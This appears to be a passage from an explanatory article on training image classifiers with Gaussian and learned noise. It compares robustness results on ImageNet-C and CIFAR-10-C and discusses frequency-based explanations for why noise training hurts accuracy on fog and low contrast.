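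The compressed files are also the more realistic test for ordinary photographs, which are usually compressed after the camera sensor adds noise.

### Training against learned noise

Training on a fixed noise leaves open which noise to choose. Rusak and colleagues left the choice to their noise generator, which turns random numbers into noise and learns to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier learns to lower it:

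min over θ, max over φ: E_(x,y) E_(δ from p_φ) [ L(θ, clip(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖₂ fixed.

Here φ stands for the weights of the generator and p_φ for the noise distribution it produces. Adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for every image, whereas the generator learns one distribution for all images and does not take the image as input. Its filters each cover a single pixel, which keeps the noise independent across pixels. Rusak and colleagues set the length of the noise at 135 to match their Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5.

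In the first test, the generator attacked a standard network. Its noise caused an error at a median length of 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. A linear classifier with many small weights would be less sensitive to the shape of the noise. The standard network therefore responds to more than the variance, or perhaps to links between the three colour values of a pixel, which the generator can control.

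They kept half of each batch clean, added noise from the current generator to 30% of the images, and added noise from earlier versions of the generator to the other 20% so that the classifier would stay robust to it. Three times per epoch they replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch, because a generator can settle on one pattern and stop finding more harmful ones. The successive generators produced many different noise distributions during training.

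To measure the result, they trained new generators against each finished classifier:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Newly learned noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

(The figures are median lengths at the first error. The standard network's 15.7 is an average over four generators.)

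Gaussian training doubled the tolerance of learned noise as well, even though the new generators had adapted to the trained network. This is good evidence for transfer among types of noise that are applied to each pixel independently. Training on learned noise had a much larger effect, multiplying the tolerance of learned noise by six and of Gaussian noise by three and a half.

The advantage is small on ImageNet-C, where the network trained on learned noise scored 51.1% over all fifteen corruptions, compared with 49.4% for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. On the benchmark's three types of noise, it did no better than the network trained on five levels of Gaussian noise. Much of its extra tolerance is to noise stronger than the benchmark contains. On MNIST-C, the handwritten-digit version of the benchmark, the two methods tied at 92.4%, up from 86.9% for standard training.

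When training left out noise from earlier generators, the ImageNet-C score fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below plain Gaussian training. The size of the generator mattered less, since one with only 12 adjustable weights still reached 49.5%.

Rusak and colleagues also tried a generator that could link pixels within 3-by-3 squares. They reduced the length of its noise to 70 because linked noise does more damage. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, which they attribute to snowflakes resembling small clumps of noise. Average accuracy over all corruptions fell slightly, to 50.4%. Adding training images repainted in the style of artworks raised the average to 52.6%, the best result in their study.

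### Transfer beyond noise

Researchers disagree more about whether noise training helps with image damage other than noise. Rusak and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on the twelve other corruptions in ImageNet-C from 42.3% to 47.1%, though the gains were uneven and accuracy on fog fell slightly. They chose σ = 0.5 by its score on the benchmark itself, which makes the gain look a little larger than it would on a fresh test. But they saw a similar improvement with a different network, DenseNet-121, where learned noise raised accuracy from 44.0% to 46.8%.

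*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) reports that ordinary Gaussian training gave almost no gain on other corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The average error relative to a standard network was 0.887 over all corruptions but 0.995 with the three noise types excluded, so errors on the noises must have fallen by more than half. The paper's own method, which adds noise only to a randomly placed patch of each image, did help with other corruptions. On ImageNet-C, however, it scored 43.7% with the noises excluded, less than Rusak and colleagues got with noise over the whole image.

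Clean training images seem to matter more for accuracy on corruptions than they did for transfer between noises. Kireev and colleagues compared training on half-noisy and fully noisy batches using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When every image was noisy, the best σ they found for accuracy on corruptions was 0.001, the smallest in their final search, and even that did harm. With half-noisy batches, much stronger noise helped. Those batches did not fully eliminate σ-overfitting, however. The loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45, so even transfer from strong to weaker Gaussian noise was incomplete.

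A 2026 experiment by Preble and colleagues suggests a similar boundary between noise and other image damage. They added noise inside a network, shaped it using one kind of damage, and tested whether it helped against another. Noise shaped using Gaussian noise worked well against impulse noise, and the reverse was also true. Most other pairs of damage types showed little or no benefit, with brightness and snow as a partial exception. The researchers expected ordinary Gaussian augmentation to do little against damage such as blur or rotation, but did not test this.

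Benchmarks apply artificial damage to clean photographs, so Jang and colleagues also collected 102 real pictures of vehicles in rain, snow or fog, and 102 in clear conditions. A VGG-19 trained on both Gaussian and cloudy noise matched the standard network on the clear pictures and beat it on the bad-weather ones, with a significant advantage where human raters had judged the visual noise moderate or strong. The cloudy noise may explain much of this advantage because, like fog and heavy rain, it affects neighbouring pixels together.

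## Why noise training helps with noise but hurts with fog and low contrast

Gaussian noise augmentation makes networks worse at handling some kinds of image damage, above all fog and low contrast. Ford and colleagues measured the losses on CIFAR-10-C, using their network trained with σ up to 0.1. The table gives average accuracy over five levels of severity, leaving out the noise types:

| Corruption | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
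| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
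| Pixelation | 74.0% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |

Noise training lowered accuracy on eight of these corruptions and raised it on four. Average accuracy across all twelve fell from 80.7% to 79.4%. The network's higher overall benchmark score (81.2%, against 76.3% for standard training) therefore came entirely from the noise types.

The losses grow quickly with severity. Noise training lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 90.5% at the mildest contrast setting, but from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe, not far above the 10% that guessing would give. In the thickest fog, it lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 38.0%. Stronger training noise increased the losses, and with σ up to 0.4, average accuracy on contrast was 41.5%.

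Noise training lowered accuracy on four of the five types of blur, most of all on motion blur. The exception was glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so resembles noise more than it resembles the other blurs. Adversarial training is similarly weak on fog and contrast, but it did better than noise training on every type of blur.

On ImageNet the losses were smaller. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions themselves, noise training lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast and from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog. It slightly raised accuracy on defocus and zoom blur. On the benchmark's compressed files the losses nearly disappeared, and in the mildest fog the noise-trained network was more accurate, at 62.9% against 61.3%. This may be one reason why Rusak and colleagues, who used the compressed files, saw only a slight fall on fog.

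### Coarse patterns and fine detail

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light and dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens from top to bottom, while high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or the weave of a cloth. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern in a picture, and the square of that strength is the pattern's energy.

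Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency on average, while photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Suppose a coarse pattern in a picture has strength 2 and a fine one has strength 0.05. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each by about 0.1, which is 5% of the coarse pattern's strength but twice the fine one's. A network trained on noisy pictures does best by relying on the coarse patterns and ignoring the fine ones, much as the linear model shrinks its weights on weak features.

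Fog and low contrast mainly change the coarse patterns. Fog adds broad, smooth patches of brightness. Lowering the contrast to a fraction c replaces each pixel value x with m + c(x − m), where m is the picture's mean, so the change is

−(1 − c)(x − m).

Lowering a picture's contrast is equivalent to adding a faint negative of the picture. The change is therefore concentrated at the same frequencies as the picture, mostly the low ones that carry coarse patterns. If noise training makes a network depend more on coarse patterns, damage to them should hurt it more.

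### Testing the frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but was slightly more sensitive than the standard network at the very lowest. The same was true of ImageNet networks.

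They then filtered random noise to keep only some of its frequencies and rescaled it to an ℓ2 norm of 8. With only the nine lowest of the 1,024 frequencies in the noise, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one, but the noise-trained network did far better on high-frequency noise.

For a third test, they measured how much of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies:

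share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here C(x) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that removes the coarsest patterns and keeps the other 729 frequencies. For Gaussian noise, the share would be about 71%. Yin and colleagues plotted the change in accuracy from noise training against this share, and found that accuracy tended to rise for corruptions with a high share and fall for those with a low one. The plot alone is modest evidence, because the noises lie towards one end and fog and contrast towards the other, so a few corruptions probably determine most of the slope.

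Their experiment with filters is more informative because it changes which frequencies a network can use without adding any noise. They trained a CIFAR-10 network behind a filter that removes fine detail:

| Corruption | Standard training | Fine detail removed | Noise training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 71.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 57.0% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 92.3% |
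| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 60.0% | 83.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% | 79.1% |

Removing fine detail reproduced about half of the losses on fog and contrast, but only about a quarter of the gain on shot noise and a fifth of the gain on impulse noise. This suggests that noise-trained networks do more than ignore fine detail, although a different filter might have reproduced more of these changes. The networks may also learn to average neighbouring pixels differently depending on the picture, which a fixed filter cannot do.

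The opposite filter, which removes coarse patterns, raised an ImageNet network's accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, this filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though less on fog and contrast than on noise.

The results also vary between experiments. The standard network of Yin and colleagues scored 10 points lower on contrast than that of Ford and colleagues, so the loss from noise training was 25 points instead of 33. Yin and colleagues also found that noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur by 6 points, while Ford and colleagues found a slight fall. A noise-trained network should handle blur better because it hardly uses the fine detail that blur removes, but strong blur also removes medium-sized patterns, which the network may depend on more than a standard network does.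 The net effect could easily differ between types of blur.

### Training on noise shaped like fog

If frequency were the whole story, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise that has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on it did make the network more robust to single wave patterns at low frequencies. But it lowered accuracy on fog at every severity:

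| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues hypothesise that fog noise failed because most of a photograph's energy lies at low frequencies, which makes it easier for a network to learn to ignore fine detail than coarse patterns. They support this with networks trained and tested on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. A network given only blobs of colour still classified over 30% of pictures correctly, and accuracy fell much faster as they removed coarse patterns than as they removed fine ones. These results show that networks depend more on coarse patterns, but not that this is why fog noise failed.

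Another possible reason is that fog noise matches fog only in the average strength of each pattern. Real fog brightens the picture and lowers its contrast, while fog noise darkens as often as it brightens and doesn't lower the contrast of the original picture.

Fog and low contrast wash out the image, and this may matter more than which frequencies they affect. Noise training teaches a network to discount faint variations, and lowering the contrast makes both coarse and fine patterns faint. A network could then fail on low-contrast images because it treats the picture itself as noise. This would fit the steep fall in accuracy as contrast decreases, and it would also explain why training on fog noise hurts. However, this is conjecture, and none of these experiments distinguishes it from the frequency explanation.

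Later studies support only parts of that explanation. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples or fabrics. Networks trained on these tasks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, and even mild fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70%. Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. This supports the idea that networks fail in fog because they rely on coarse patterns, although the filter also removed some of the fog from the test images, which must account for part of the gain.

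A preference for low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust to noise. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) describes a network that a penalty on large weights had pushed towards low frequencies. As expected, it did better than an ordinary network on low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster in Gaussian noise. The paper tentatively suggests that the penalty had removed redundant features that help when noise damages the coarse patterns too.

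Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured each network's reliance on low frequencies by its accuracy on images with fine detail removed, relative to its accuracy on the originals. This measure had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted images across the full set of networks. Some ability to use fine detail was associated with better accuracy. But their robustness score averages over many corruptions, so gains on noise and losses on fog could cancel out. The study shows that reliance on low frequencies poorly predicts overall robustness, but it provides little evidence about the trade-off between particular corruptions.

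### Why ignoring fine detail does not stop attacks

Several proposed defences assume that adversarial perturbations are mainly fine detail, which JPEG compression or another filter could remove. Yin and colleagues used PGD to attack every test image and calculated which frequencies the successful perturbations contained. For the standard network, the energy was spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. The perturbations therefore had a lot of fine detail compared with a photograph, but they also had plenty of energy at low frequencies.

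Making a network ignore fine detail removes only some of an attacker's options, because the attacker can search for a damaging coarse pattern instead. The standard network was sensitive to added wave patterns at nearly every frequency, including coarse ones. The perturbations that fooled an adversarially trained network consisted mainly of coarse patterns, as photographs do.

Some attacks of this kind need no knowledge of the network. Adding a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 24 to ImageNet pictures could reduce accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

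Among the networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared, those that relied more on low frequencies were also more robust to PGD. But the most robust ones had all undergone adversarial training, which could produce both properties independently. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested more directly whether frequency reliance affects robustness by steering networks towards chosen frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all patterns outside a chosen band, so that only that band carried useful information about the object.

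Steering networks towards low frequencies greatly changed which frequencies they relied on, but improved robust accuracy only modestly at best. Steering them towards the middle band that people depend on to recognise objects, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, made them easier to fool. Shao and colleagues also trained networks to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, and these gained more robustness than the steered networks even though their frequency reliance shifted much less. A preference for low frequencies may therefore be largely a by-product of robust training. This agrees with the modest protection that noise training gives against attacks, although Shao and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise augmentation.

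### Noise on part of the image

One remedy is to leave part of each training image clean. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* does this with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a square. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, the square is 25 pixels wide and σ varies from 0 to 1. The square can be centred anywhere in the image, so part of it often lies outside. With a very large square, the method becomes ordinary Gaussian augmentation. With very strong noise, it approaches Cutout, an older method that replaces a square of the image with a uniform colour.

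On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 96.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.2% for standard training and 94.1% for training with noise over the whole image. It made about 14% fewer errors than the standard network on corruptions other than noise.

On ImageNet, with corruptions applied directly, training with noise over the whole image raised a ResNet-50's errors by 7% on fog and 5% on contrast. Patch Gaussian lowered them by 2% and 4%, and it also reduced errors on Gaussian noise slightly more than whole-image noise did. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers chose each method's settings with a rule that required high accuracy on clean images. The rule led to a maximum σ of 0.1 for whole-image noise and 1.0 for Patch Gaussian.

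The improvement probably occurs because the network can still learn from fine detail in the clean part of each image. On test images with all coarse patterns removed, the Patch Gaussian network did about as well as the standard one, while the network trained on noise over the whole image did much worse. The Patch Gaussian network's first layer still responded to fine detail, but fine noise had relatively little effect on its final answers.

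*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a vision transformer trained without labels and tested on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to patches raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%, but only from 38.4% to 40.2% on fog and from 45.8% to 47.8% on contrast. Accuracy fell by one or two points on defocus blur, Gaussian blur and snow. Noise on patches therefore seems to avoid the large losses on fog and contrast, but it still helps mainly with noise.

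### More varied augmentation

Yin and colleagues recommended training on a wider variety of image changes. They tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests robustness to those changes.

| CIFAR-10-C | Standard training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
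| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, but noise training was still much better than AutoAugment on shot noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. On ImageNet, average accuracy over twelve corruptions was closer, at 58.8% for AutoAugment and 57.4% for noise training, though noise training led by about 10 points on each type of noise. Combining the methods can also help. In the Patch Gaussian experiments, adding noise patches to AutoAugment lowered a ResNet-50's average error on corruptions by about 9%.

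AutoAugment's lead on contrast may be partly due to the operations that remained, since some of them could still resemble the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated how much such resemblance matters. They described each image change by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. They then drew 100,000 random examples of an augmentation and measured the distance from the closest one to the average example of a corruption:

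distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

Here f gives the effect on the hidden layer, a is a sampled augmentation, and c is a sampled corruption. The formula uses the closest example because a network can learn to handle a corruption even if only a small share of its training images resemble it.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a shorter distance between the training transformations and the corruption clearly correlated with a lower error rate (rank correlation above 0.6). Patch Gaussian was close to the noise types and also to glass blur, which fits the large gain on glass blur that Ford and colleagues found. But the measure worked poorly for brightness and did not predict AutoAugment's results on fog. The measure also explains gains better than losses. It gives a reason why noise training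 might not help with low contrast, but not why it lowers accuracy by 33 points.

They then built new benchmarks from corruptions that were far from the existing ones by a related measure but about equally hard for a network with standard training:

| Error rate | CIFAR-10-C | New CIFAR-10 set | ImageNet-C | New ImageNet set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
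| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. AutoAugment started with a smaller advantage but kept more of it, probably because a varied mixture is more likely to include something similar to an unfamiliar corruption. But its remaining advantage on ImageNet depended on two of the ten new corruptions, a kind of noise and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. Without those two, the error rates were 57.4% for standard training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian.

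Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% with standard training to 93.4%, because the training images included other, similar kinds of noise. Accuracy on contrast rose from 82.3% to 90.2%, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.
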